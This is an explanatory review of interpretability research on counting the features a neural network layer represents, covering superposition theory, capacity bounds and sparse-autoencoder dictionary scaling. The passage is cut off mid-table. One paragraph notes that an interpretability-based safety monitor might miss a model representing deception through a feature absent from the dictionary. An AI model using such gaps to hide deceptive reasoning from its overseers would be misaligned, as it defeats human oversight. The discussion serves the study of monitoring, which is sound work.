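# Estimating How Many Features a Neural Network Layer Represents, and Whether the Number Changes with Depth

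## What it means to count the features in a layer

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, try to explain those numbers in terms of *features*, which are properties of the input that the layer represents, such as "this text is in French" or "the sentence mentions a dog". How many features a layer represents is an open question. A layer can represent more features than it has numbers, so the length of the list doesn't settle it. Researchers have estimated the number using geometry, information theory, and auxiliary networks trained on a layer's output, and their answers differ by orders of magnitude. Much of the disagreement arises because "how many" can refer to several different counts.

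### Activation vectors, neurons and the residual stream

Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers, called an *activation vector*, for each token at each layer. The number of entries in this vector is the layer's *width*, d. The vector can be pictured as an arrow in a d-dimensional space, called the *activation space*.

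One such list, the *residual stream*, runs through the whole network. It starts out as an encoding of the token, and every layer reads from it and adds something to it, so its width is the same at every depth. Two kinds of component add to it: attention, which moves information between tokens, and the *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron), which consists of ordinary neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, classically the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The MLP output is the sum of these contributions over all the neurons.

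### Features as directions

There is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three. If any function of the input counts, "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", and the number of features has no limit. If only properties that people can understand count, the definition excludes properties that a network uses but people don't yet understand, such as an unfamiliar chemical structure that helps to predict how proteins fold. They chose to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they concede that this is slightly circular. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use the permissive definition for the sake of the mathematics. They define a feature as a function that assigns a number to each text, independent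 of any model, and then ask whether a model's activations carry that number.

Nearly all attempts at counting add an assumption, the *linear representation hypothesis*: each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on the current input. In symbols,

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_N v_N,

where x is the activation vector, the f's are the strengths, the v's are the directions and N is the unknown number of features. Only this final step is linear. Working out from the raw tokens whether a sentence is sarcastic may take a great deal of nonlinear computation. Elhage and colleagues give a practical reason to expect the format: a neuron begins by taking a weighted sum, so it can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in a single step. Still, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*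 (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on the correct formulation of the hypothesis, and any count that assumes it inherits the doubt.

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a layer represents more than d features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called *superposition*. This overlap causes *interference*, where a reading along one feature's direction also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Interference is low when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

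Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. The width stayed at two, so the increase from two stored features to five came from the change in the data.

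Superposition is one explanation for *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. But polysemantic neurons do not prove that a layer has more features than dimensions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which two features start on two neurons, one each, and are then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular and the two dimensions still hold only two features.

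### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition has two features and one dimension, and Shi and colleagues solve it exactly. Each feature is independently present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0). When present, feature 1 adds +1 to the dimension and feature 2 adds −1. A decoder must recover both features from the resulting number. The threshold decoder reads feature 1 as present if the number is positive, feature 2 as present if it is negative, and neither if it is zero.

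| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Probability | Stored number | Threshold decoder's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | (1 − p)² | 0 | neither (correct) |
| present | absent | p(1 − p) | +1 | feature 1 (correct) |
| absent | present | p(1 − p) | −1 | feature 2 (correct) |
| present | present | p² | 0 | neither (wrong on both) |

The decoder fails only when both features occur, so its average squared error on each feature is p². A decoder that always outputs the feature's average would have an error equal to the feature's variance, p(1 − p). The unexplained share of the variance is therefore p²/[p(1 − p)], or p/(1 − p). At p = 0.01 this is about 1%, so the decoder recovers both features almost perfectly. At p = 0.1 it is 11%, and at p = 0.5 it is 100%, which is no better than always outputting the average.

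A linear decoder can only output a constant plus a multiple of the stored number. If each feature has variance v, the stored number, which is the difference of two independent features, has variance 2v and covariance v with feature 1. The share of feature 1's variance that the best linear rule explains is the squared correlation, v²/(v × 2v) = 1/2. This share does not depend on the probability p, so making the features rarer does not help. The best rule is p plus half the stored number. For rare features, it outputs about 1/2 when feature 1 is present and about −1/2 when feature 2 is present, even though feature 1 is absent in the second case. The rule makes this error because, unlike a threshold, it cannot give the same output for −1 and 0 while still responding to 1.

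If a feature counts when a decoder leaves no more than 5% of its variance unexplained, this layer holds two features with the threshold decoder, provided p is below about 0.048, and none with linear decoders. Had the layer given its one dimension to feature 1 and dropped feature 2, a linear decoder would have read feature 1 perfectly. But that layout is worse for sparse data. If its decoder always treats feature 2 as absent, its total squared error is p, compared with 2p² for the shared layout, so the shared layout has lower error whenever p is under one half. Training also produces the shared layout. In the networks of Elhage and colleagues, opposed pairs were the first form of superposition to appear as features became sparser, and they never appeared in networks without a ReLU at the output.

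### How a sparse autoencoder works

Unlike in the example, the features in a trained language model and their directions are not known from the start. Researchers usually estimate them with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector by combining a few vectors from a large set. Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to an MLP layer of 512 neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied them to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic.

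An SAE has two stages. The *encoder* contains n units, the *latents*. Each latent takes its own weighted sum of the activation vector, adds a constant and applies a ReLU, so that it is either silent or active to some positive degree. The *decoder* holds one direction in activation space for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the activation of its latent, adds up the results together with a constant vector, and so arrives at a reconstruction of the original. Training adjusts all of these weights to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

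loss = (squared distance between original and reconstruction) + λ × (sum of the latents' activations).

The first term favors accurate reconstruction, but on its own it would let the SAE use many latents at once in arbitrary combinations. The second term penalizes latent activations, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses. Keeping every latent inactive would minimize this term, so the first is needed to prevent that. Templeton and colleagues also multiply each activation in the second term by the length of the latent's decoder direction. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making activations tiny and directions correspondingly long.

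Three numbers describe a trained SAE. The *dictionary size*, n, is the number of latents, which the researcher chooses. *L0* is the average number of latents active per input; some designs fix it in advance, in which case it is written k. The *reconstruction error* is the share of the variance in the activation vectors that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In all three, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction error was at most 35%.

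The value n is not the number of features. Some latents are *dead*, which Templeton and colleagues define as never activating in a sample of 10 million tokens. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents during training, directing them toward inputs that the SAE reconstructed poorly. Live latents are only candidate features, since each may combine several features or capture part of one. Larger dictionaries also often divide one latent into several narrower ones (*feature splitting*). Many papers, including both of these, call the latents themselves "features", which makes n look like a finding even though the researchers chose it.

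Without an independent count, nobody can tell whether a list of discovered features is complete. Templeton and colleagues wrote, "We don't have an estimate of how many features there are," adding that they were probably orders of magnitude short even in the one layer they studied, and that they did not know how they would recognise a full set. Their dictionaries contained latents for deception, bias and biological weapons. If a safety monitor built on such a dictionary finds no active deception latent, the model may not be representing deception, or it may be representing it through a feature that the dictionary lacks. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires some idea of how many features are missing.

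### Five different counts

Shi and colleagues reviewed the field's open problems and concluded that the question "How many features does a model have?" needs reformulating before anyone can answer it. Even for a single layer, at least five different counts are called "the number of features". The one-dimensional example shows how they differ, here with p = 0.01 and the 5% tolerance used above.

| What the count covers | Value in the example | Estimator that bears on it |
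|---|---|---|
| Directions that could fit | 2 | theoretical capacity |
| Features that can be read back | 2 with a threshold, 0 with a linear decoder | dictionary-size scaling curves; the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity |
| Features the network uses | 0, 1 or 2, depending on later layers | none directly |
| Features active on one input | 0.02 on average | L0, for a chosen level of reconstruction |
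| Independent dimensions of variation | at most 1 | intrinsic dimension |

Theoretical capacity is an upper limit on how many features a layer of a given width could represent under stated conditions. A trained layer may represent far fewer.

The number of features that can be read back comes closest to what most people mean by the question, and it depends on the decoder. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) draws on older work for a related point, that information can be present in a layer without being linearly decodable, and that successful decoding is less informative the more complex the decoder. An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a threshold, so it belongs to the same family as the threshold decoder in the example. Bricken and colleagues preferred SAEs to more powerful algorithms partly because a stronger method might recover features that the network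 itself cannot read, whereas an SAE is built much like an MLP layer. Scaling curves and the reconstruction trade-off provide only indirect evidence about this count, since they measure how well n latents rebuild the activation vector and not whether each latent matches a feature. A direct measurement would fix a list of features, a tolerance and a class of decoders, and Shi and colleagues found no report of such a measurement for any trained network.

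A feature can be readable from a layer even if the network doesn't use it. Shi and colleagues review a proof that suitable random one-layer networks, without any training, let a linear decoder detect whether any given pair of inputs is active together. To show that a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and observe the output. These experiments test features one at a time and don't give a total.

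Far fewer features are active on one input than are available to the layer. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), a layer should have many more neurons than active features, many more features than neurons, and many more possible patterns of active features than features. Superposition assumes this ordering, but nobody has measured it in a particular model. The *effective number of features* is the exponential of the entropy of how activation is shared among latents. It falls between the number active on one input and the total number available, because it covers a whole sample of inputs but gives rare latents little weight.

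Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the activation vectors vary locally. Shi and colleagues describe language models in which the days of the week lie around a circle, and this arrangement can be correctly counted in three ways. It has seven features if each day counts as one, it occupies two dimensions of the activation space, and its intrinsic dimension is one because a point can move only along the circle.

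### Residual stream, MLP output or neurons

The number of features also depends on where in the layer they are counted. The residual stream carries the sum of everything earlier layers have added, so a count there includes features that the current layer did not help compute. A count on the MLP output covers only one layer's contribution, in a space of the same width. The neurons form a third space, usually wider than the residual stream. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller, so SAEs trained on it need less compute. Elhage and colleagues argue that applying the nonlinear function to each neuron separately encourages features to align with individual neurons, and that nothing comparable encourages them to align with individual coordinates of the residual stream.

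Several papers from 2026 suggest that features line up with neurons more often than researchers had assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through a Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata goes furthest in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons of a much-studied image model. Cammarata also estimates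 that, in a language model, roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main function.

If that is right, an MLP layer might have about as many features as neurons, or twice as many if the poles are counted separately. Either count would be far below the size of the largest dictionaries. However, the 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it changes with the threshold for weak activations and with what one accepts as "one thing". The residual stream would also still have superposition where an MLP layer has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, because the vectors those neurons write cannot all be perpendicular, even if every neuron has exactly one function.

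## How many features a layer could hold

When features outnumber dimensions, the number a layer can hold depends on how much interference the rest of the network can tolerate. Superposition theory gives a set of bounds relating the layer's width d to the number of features N. Several also involve k, the number of features active on one input. The numerical examples below use natural logarithms and d = 4096, the width of several mid-sized language models.

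### How sparsity raises the number stored

In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which produced the pentagon described earlier, each input is a list of N artificial features. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list by a matrix W to get d numbers, multiplies those by the transpose of W, adds a constant to each entry and applies a ReLU. Training adjusts W and the constants to make the output match the input, weighting errors on important features more heavily. The i-th column of W, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. The column's length ends up near 1 if the network stores the feature and near 0 if it doesn't, so the sum of the squared lengths roughly counts the stored features.

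In an experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues divided the number of dimensions by the number of stored features. This ratio fell as the features became sparser, but it plateaued at 1 and again at 1/2, where the features had formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Doubling the width doubled the number of stored features. Giving the network more features to represent did not change the number it stored, provided they already far outnumbered the dimensions.

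Sparsity has this effect because the loss is an average over inputs with different numbers of active features. As features become rarer, inputs with at most one active feature come to make up most of the average. On those inputs, the ReLU removes negative interference without increasing the loss, and a slightly negative constant removes small positive interference as well. Without the ReLU, storing more than d features never lowers the loss.

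Elhage and colleagues derived an upper limit on the number of features from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse list of numbers from a smaller set of measurements. If each of N features is active with probability p, the layer's width d must be at least of order N p log(1/p). For a given p, N can therefore grow only in proportion to d. The limit includes an unspecified constant factor. If that factor is 1, a layer with 4,096 dimensions could hold about 89,000 features at p = 1/100, 590,000 at p = 1/1,000 and 300 million at p = 1/1,000,000. Features this rare do exist. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. A real layer mixes common and rare features, so no single p describes it.

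### Fractions of a dimension

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measured how much of the space each feature takes up. They call this its *capacity*:

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Elhage and colleagues had introduced the same quantity as a feature's "dimensionality". A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and each member of an opposed pair has 1/2. In a regular pentagon, a feature's squared overlap is 1 with itself, 0.095 with each of its two neighbors and 0.655 with each of the other two. These add up to 2.5, so its capacity is 1/2.5, or 2/5.

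The capacities of all the features cannot add up to more than d. Those of the five features in the pentagon add up to exactly 2, the number of dimensions they share. Because d limits only the total, N can be any size if the individual capacities are small enough. A layer with 4,096 dimensions could represent 4,096 features with one dimension each, or 4 million with about a thousandth of a dimension each.

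Scherlis and colleagues solved a small model exactly to find out which division training would favor. The model must compute a weighted sum of the squares of many independent features using fewer dimensions than features. At the optimum, the most important features get a whole dimension each, the least important get none, and those in between share dimensions. Sharing requires the features' kurtosis κ (the average fourth power divided by the squared variance, for features that average zero) to exceed 3, its value for a bell curve. Features share when their importance lies between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ, where λ is a cutoff that depends on how many dimensions are available.

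Sparse features easily meet this condition. Suppose a feature is +1 or −1 with total probability p and otherwise zero. Its kurtosis is 1/p, so sharing dimensions becomes worthwhile once p drops below 1/3. At p = 1/100, features can differ 50-fold in importance and still share dimensions, and at p = 1/10,000 they can differ 5,000-fold. The optimum uses all the capacity in every case. The number of stored features still depends on how many features in the data fall within that range of importance, and nobody knows that number for a language model.

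### How far apart the directions can be

Another approach is to ask how much N directions must overlap. Give every direction a length of 1, so that the overlap of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, and write all the overlaps in an N-by-N table. The diagonal entries are all 1. Because the directions lie in d dimensions, the table has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, and these add up to N. The squares of all the entries must then add up to at least N²/d. Subtracting the N diagonal entries and averaging over the rest gives

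average squared overlap ≥ (N − d) / (d(N − 1)).

The largest overlap is at least the square root of this quantity, a limit called the *Welch bound*. At d = 4096, the bound is 0.01554 for 400,000 features and 0.01562 for 40 million. It never exceeds 1/64 (0.015625), however large N becomes, so it doesn't limit N for a layer that can tolerate overlaps of up to 1/64.

The Welch bound gives the least overlap possible in principle. To find out what is achievable, mathematicians use random directions, which are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. This is the idea behind the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which researchers often cite in support of superposition. Garg and colleagues prove a version with explicit constants, which implies that N directions with every overlap below μ exist whenever N is less than e^(dμ²/4). At d = 4096 this guarantees 28,000 directions for μ = 0.1, 10 billion for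 μ = 0.15 and 6 × 10¹⁷ for μ = 0.2. Raising μ from 0.1 to 0.15 lowers the smallest permitted angle only from 84 to 81 degrees but multiplies the guaranteed number of directions by about 360,000.

A decoder may be unable to recover the features even when every pair of feature directions is well separated. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The vectors sum to zero, so an input with all three features equally active produces the same activation vector as an input with none, and no decoder can tell the two apart.

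Feature directions also don't strictly need to be separated. Garg and colleagues construct features whose directions are almost parallel because they all share one large component. A linear readout still works if the direction it uses for each feature is orthogonal to the shared component. The overlap that matters is between a feature's readout direction and the directions of the other features. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) prove in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that the floor on the average squared overlap still applies to these overlaps, once each readout is scaled to respond with strength 1 to its own feature.

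### Reading back many features at once

Interference adds up when many features are active. Suppose 100 features are active with strength 1, and every overlap is as small as the Welch bound allows, about 1/64. If all the interference has the same sign, it totals 100/64, or about 1.6, which is larger than the signal. By this reasoning, the error is guaranteed to stay below 1/2 only if at most about 32 features are active.

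A better choice of directions doesn't help much if one fixed linear readout must work for every combination of k active features. Garg and colleagues prove that, for N features, a width of order k² log N is enough and a width of order (k²/log k) log(N/k) is necessary. With k = 100 and a tolerance of about 1/2, the proof that this width is necessary applies only above roughly 20 million features. Adding a bias and an activation function after the readout does not significantly raise the number of features. The threshold decoder in the earlier two-feature example did well because it was judged on average error, and it still failed whenever both features occurred.

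More elaborate decoders need far less width. In *sparse recovery*, the decoder picks the set of feature strengths that reproduces the activation vector with the smallest sum of absolute values. This recovers the true strengths exactly if every small group of feature directions is close enough to perpendicular. Suitable random directions meet this condition, and a width of order k log(N/k) is then enough for every combination of k active features.

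A single linear readout also needs much less width if it only has to work on typical inputs. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) considers random directions and any one fixed set of k active features. Without noise, a width of (2k/ε²) ln(2N/δ) is enough to keep the interference on all N readings below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The table compares the three requirements for k = 100, ε = 1/2 and δ = 1/100.

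| Readout | Sufficient width | N = 400,000 | N = 40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse recovery, every combination | k ln(N/k), constant omitted | 830 | 1,290 |
| One linear readout, typical inputs (Vompa) | (2k/ε²) ln(2N/δ) | 14,600 | 18,200 |
| One linear readout, every combination (Garg and colleagues) | (4k²/ε²) ln N | 2.1 million | 2.8 million |

The formula in the sparse-recovery row shows that enormous numbers of features are conceivable, but it cannot serve as an estimate. It omits a constant that multiplies the required width, and N depends exponentially on the width. For d = 4096 and k = 100, solving k ln(N/k) = 4096 gives about 6 × 10¹⁹ features. With a constant of 2 the answer drops to 80 billion, and with a constant of 4 it drops to 2.8 million.

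Vompa's formula includes its constant, and its result depends very strongly on k. At d = 4096, with the same tolerances, it guarantees room for 660 million features if 20 are active at once, 3.9 million if 25 are active and 130,000 if 30 are. At 50 it guarantees fewer than the 4,096 that perpendicular directions would provide. The formula is conservative, but interference is still a problem at k = 100. Interference from 100 active features of strength 1 in random directions has a standard deviation of √(100/4096), or 0.16, so a cutoff of 1/2 is 3.2 standard deviations from zero. If the interference follows a bell curve and there are a million inactive features, about 700 of them would cross the cutoff by chance, or seven for each of the 100 active features.

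Which of these limits applies to a language model depends on how its later layers read the residual stream. A single neuron can only apply a linear readout followed by an activation function. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can perform step-by-step sparse recovery, and suggests that these models may hold features too densely packed for ordinary SAEs to read. The proof shows what transformers could do with suitable weights, but whether training produces such weights remains open.

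Limited numerical precision doesn't give a tighter upper limit either. Shi and colleagues' general bound counts how many different activation vectors a layer can distinguish. If a vector had 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, it would hold 65,536 bits, but specifying which 100 of a million features are active takes only about 1,470 bits.

### Storing features and computing them

The bounds so far apply to features whose values already exist. A network also has to compute new features from old ones, such as a feature that is active only when two others are. Computing features takes far more neurons than storing them, according to Adler and Shavit (2024) in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Storing N features can take as few as order log N dimensions, so the number of features a layer could store grows exponentially with its dimension. For the tasks Adler and Shavit study,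 a network with d neurons per layer can compute at most order d²/log d features.

Their argument counts the bits needed to specify the task. Suppose that a single network design must be able to compute any list of M pairwise ANDs, with only its parameters determining which list. Different lists then need different parameters, and distinguishing all the possible lists takes order M log M bits. A network with a fixed number of layers of d neurons has order d² parameters. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, M log M cannot exceed order d², so M cannot exceed order d²/log d. At d = 4096, with the constant omitted, this is about 2 million.

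The bound relies on several assumptions:

- The features are Boolean, either on or off, and the proof uses inputs with only two active features.
- The outputs must come in a specified order. If order doesn't matter and the network may make some errors, the proven requirement falls to order M bits, which raises the ceiling to order d².
- The design must be able to handle every list. As Shi and colleagues point out, a network specialized for one particular list can be smaller.

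The limit holds even if the network makes mistakes, as long as it is wrong on less than half of the test inputs. Adler and Shavit construct networks that come close to the limit, using on the order of √M log M neurons per layer. Their construction assumes that at most two inputs are active. Extending it to k active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by a factor that includes 2ᵏ, which is about 10³⁰ for k = 100.

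Another construction, by Hänni and colleagues (2024) and reviewed by Shi and colleagues, computes every pairwise AND of N features using about √N neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Since there are about N²/2 pairs, d neurons would compute about d⁴ ANDs. This appears to exceed the limit, but the two results are compatible because the list "all pairs" is fixed in advance, so the network needs no parameters to specify it. The savings also may not appear at realistic sizes. In a version where each input feature has its own coordinate, the required width grows only as the eighth power of log N, but for a million features (log₂ N)⁸ is about 25 billion.

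Constants make a large difference here too. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) derives them for layers that compute threshold functions of features, including ANDs. The largest possible number of features, N, satisfies ln N ≈ d/(2ck), where c depends on the function, the success criterion and the bias of the neurons. In the most favorable case for ANDs, c is 1, which gives about 780 million features at d = 4096 and k = 100. With the bias at the midpoint instead, c is 4 and N falls to about 170, the fourth root of the earlier figure. Neither figure is a prediction for a real layer, because the formula holds in the limit where d is far larger than k log k, and here d is only about nine times larger.

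The evidence on whether training finds such solutions comes from small networks. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. The network achieved a lower loss than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which they took as a sign of computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the setup had mixed the features together in the target output, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing. Shi and colleagues, who recount the dispute, note that Bhagat and colleagues' curves come from single training runs.

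*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) revisits the task using the average fourth power of the error as the loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily than the usual square. The trained network appears to compute all 100 features. According to Shi and colleagues, each feature uses 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron serves 10 to 12 features, though the outputs are too small, at about 81% of the correct slope. With squared error on the unmixed target, the network handles only half the features. This is good evidence that a trained network can compute twice as many functions as it has neurons on one artificial task with a suitable loss, but it is far from showing that a language model reaches the theoretical limit.

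### Estimates that assume a full layer

An upper limit can serve as an estimate only if networks reach it. Adler and Shavit come close to assuming that they do when they conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimator of how many features a network computes. Similarly, anyone who knew how sparse the features were could calculate N from the toy model's upper limit by assuming that the layer is full. Assuming full layers would still not settle the number, because for 4,096 dimensions the formulas above give about 2 million computed features, or from 89,000 to 300 million stored features depending on p.

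A language model's layers may also hold fewer features than they have room for, because there might not be enough features worth storing. In the toy models, extra capacity always lowers the loss, and the researchers can supply as many features as they choose.

At a fixed number of parameters, a transformer's loss depends only weakly on its width and depth. Suppose we double a model's width and keep only a quarter of its layers. The number of parameters, which is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the square of the width, stays the same, but the total width across all layers halves. If the original model had filled its layers with distinct features, the new one would have room for only half of them at the same sparsity. Yet it can reach nearly the same loss. Either the original wasn't full, or the two models learned different features, or different layers hold many of the same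 features. The last explanation is plausible because the residual stream carries features from layer to layer, and it would mean that we shouldn't add the capacities of different layers together.

Some evidence suggests that models are short of space. Shi and colleagues describe work by Liu and colleagues (2025), whose toy model predicts that when a network packs many more features than dimensions into a layer, interference makes the loss fall in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. In open-weight language models, Liu and colleagues found that the loss fell as d to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1. However, a similar exponent could have another cause. They also treated each token as one feature and checked the geometry only in the final part of the model, which turns activations into next-token predictions.

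Researchers have also taken closeness to the Welch-type floor as a sign that training packs features efficiently. Borobia and colleagues tested this on 40 matrices of directions from released models, 24 from SAEs and 16 from the MLP layers of one model. For each matrix, they divided the average squared overlap under the best linear readout by the floor. The ratios ranged from 1.0055 to 1.2018. Random directions came closer to the floor, with ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005, so a ratio near 1 is not evidence that a model has learned to use its space well. Borobia and colleagues point out that several copies of the same set of perpendicular directions would have a ratio of exactly 1, even though no decoder could tell the duplicates apart.

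The higher ratios seem to reflect something the models learned. SAEs trained in the same way on a randomly initialized copy of one model had ratios between 1.0038 and 1.0065, lower than those trained on the real model at all ten layers compared. But we can infer little about N from the ratio. For one small model, dictionaries 5 times and 85 times the layer's width had nearly the same ratio, 1.067 and 1.073. The test also counts every latent's direction as a feature direction, even if the latent is dead, so it describes the dictionary more directly than the layer and can't show whether the layer is full.

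### The same width at every depth

Because the residual stream has the same width at every depth, none of the width bounds predicts a difference between early and late layers. Any difference in how many features they could hold has to come from the other terms in the formulas, above all sparsity. Even a small change in sparsity could matter, since in Vompa's formula going from 25 active features to 20 raises the guaranteed number of features from 3.9 million to 660 million. The importance of the features and the accuracy that later layers need could also change with depth. A later layer with sparser features would have room for more of them but might not contain more. The theory doesn't determine whether features become sparser or denser with depth, so finding out requires measurements of trained models.

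## Estimating the count by training larger and larger dictionaries

If a layer represents N features and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns them one by one, each added latent can learn a new feature until the dictionary contains all N. Any further latents should die, duplicate existing ones or fail to reduce the reconstruction error. Researchers can therefore estimate N by training SAEs of increasing size on the same layer and looking for the size at which added latents stop learning new features. They have found this point in synthetic data, but not in any large language model.

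### Signs of the right size in synthetic data

The method goes back to *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture published in December 2022. They began with synthetic data containing a known number of features. They picked 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space as the true features, and made each activation vector by adding up about five of them at varying strengths. Some features were much more common than others.

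They then trained SAEs with many combinations of dictionary size and sparsity penalty. To score an SAE, they found the latent direction that overlapped most with each true feature and averaged these overlaps, so a perfect dictionary would score 1. Dictionaries with one to eight times as many latents as there were true features recovered the features almost completely, over a nearly tenfold range of penalties.

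With a real layer there are no true features to compare against, so the team looked for signs of the right size that don't require them. Three worked on the synthetic data:

- Dead latents almost never appeared in dictionaries with 512 latents or fewer. They appeared when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too high.
- As the penalty increased, both terms of the loss stayed roughly constant over a certain range, and then the reconstruction error jumped. A dictionary that was too small had no such range, because any extra sparsity damaged its reconstructions.
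- The overlap between a dictionary and larger ones peaked when the smaller dictionary was the right size. There are many ways for a dictionary to be wrong but only one way to be right, so two dictionaries that have both found the true features must agree.

### The same signs in a small language model

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge next applied the method to a language model of their own, with six layers, 31 million parameters and a residual stream of width 256. They trained SAEs with up to 102,400 latents on its MLP layers, which had 1,024 neurons each.

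None of the three signs gave a clear answer. The team at Conjecture found no dead latents, even in the largest dictionary. The loss dropped sharply at around 1,024 latents and had a flat region at around 32,000, but no peak like the one in the synthetic data. The overlap between dictionaries of different sizes never exceeded about 0.4, so they had mostly learned different directions.

One interpretation was that even 102,400 latents were too few, in which case the layer would represent more than 100,000 features. The team described this as over 400 features per dimension of the residual stream, which would be about 100 per neuron of the MLP layer that supplied the data. They called the evidence for this interpretation very weak and listed other possible explanations, including noise in the activations, too little training, and features that don't lie along a single direction.

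A flaw in the loss function may also have contributed. The team had divided the sparsity penalty by the number of latents, so at the same setting the penalty was 100 times weaker for 102,400 latents than for 1,024, and a weaker penalty leaves fewer latents dead. Sharkey later called this choice "pretty silly" and also regretted publishing a specific number, because many readers had given it too much weight.

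A follow-up, *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* (2023), attributed the unclear results to severe undertraining. It used a far smaller model, with a residual stream of width 16 and 64 neurons in each MLP layer. The plots now looked much more like those for synthetic data, and the update "very, very tentatively" estimated that the third layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per neuron. Roughly 600 of these seemed easy to label, such as one for the period after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". The update's slides, *Minor sparse coding update* by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, describe a random sample of 31 latents. They mark six as polysemantic or possibly polysemantic, and another might be dead, so the size of the best dictionary was still only a rough guide to the number of features. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023) reproduced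 the core results in a transformer with a residual stream of width 32.

Even with synthetic data, SAEs don't always find the features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on data with 256 known features. No run recovered all of them, and 156 runs recovered none with an overlap of at least 0.95. Signs that work on one synthetic dataset may therefore fail on another, and nobody knows which dataset most resembles a language model's activations.

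### Dictionaries of up to 34 million latents

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, training their three SAEs on the residual stream at its middle layer. The computation needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so they first ran smaller experiments to find the best balance between the two. As computation increased, the loss fell roughly as a power law, and the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The curves showed no sign of a size beyond which a larger dictionary would stop being useful.

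The share of dead latents did grow with size:

| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Alive latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

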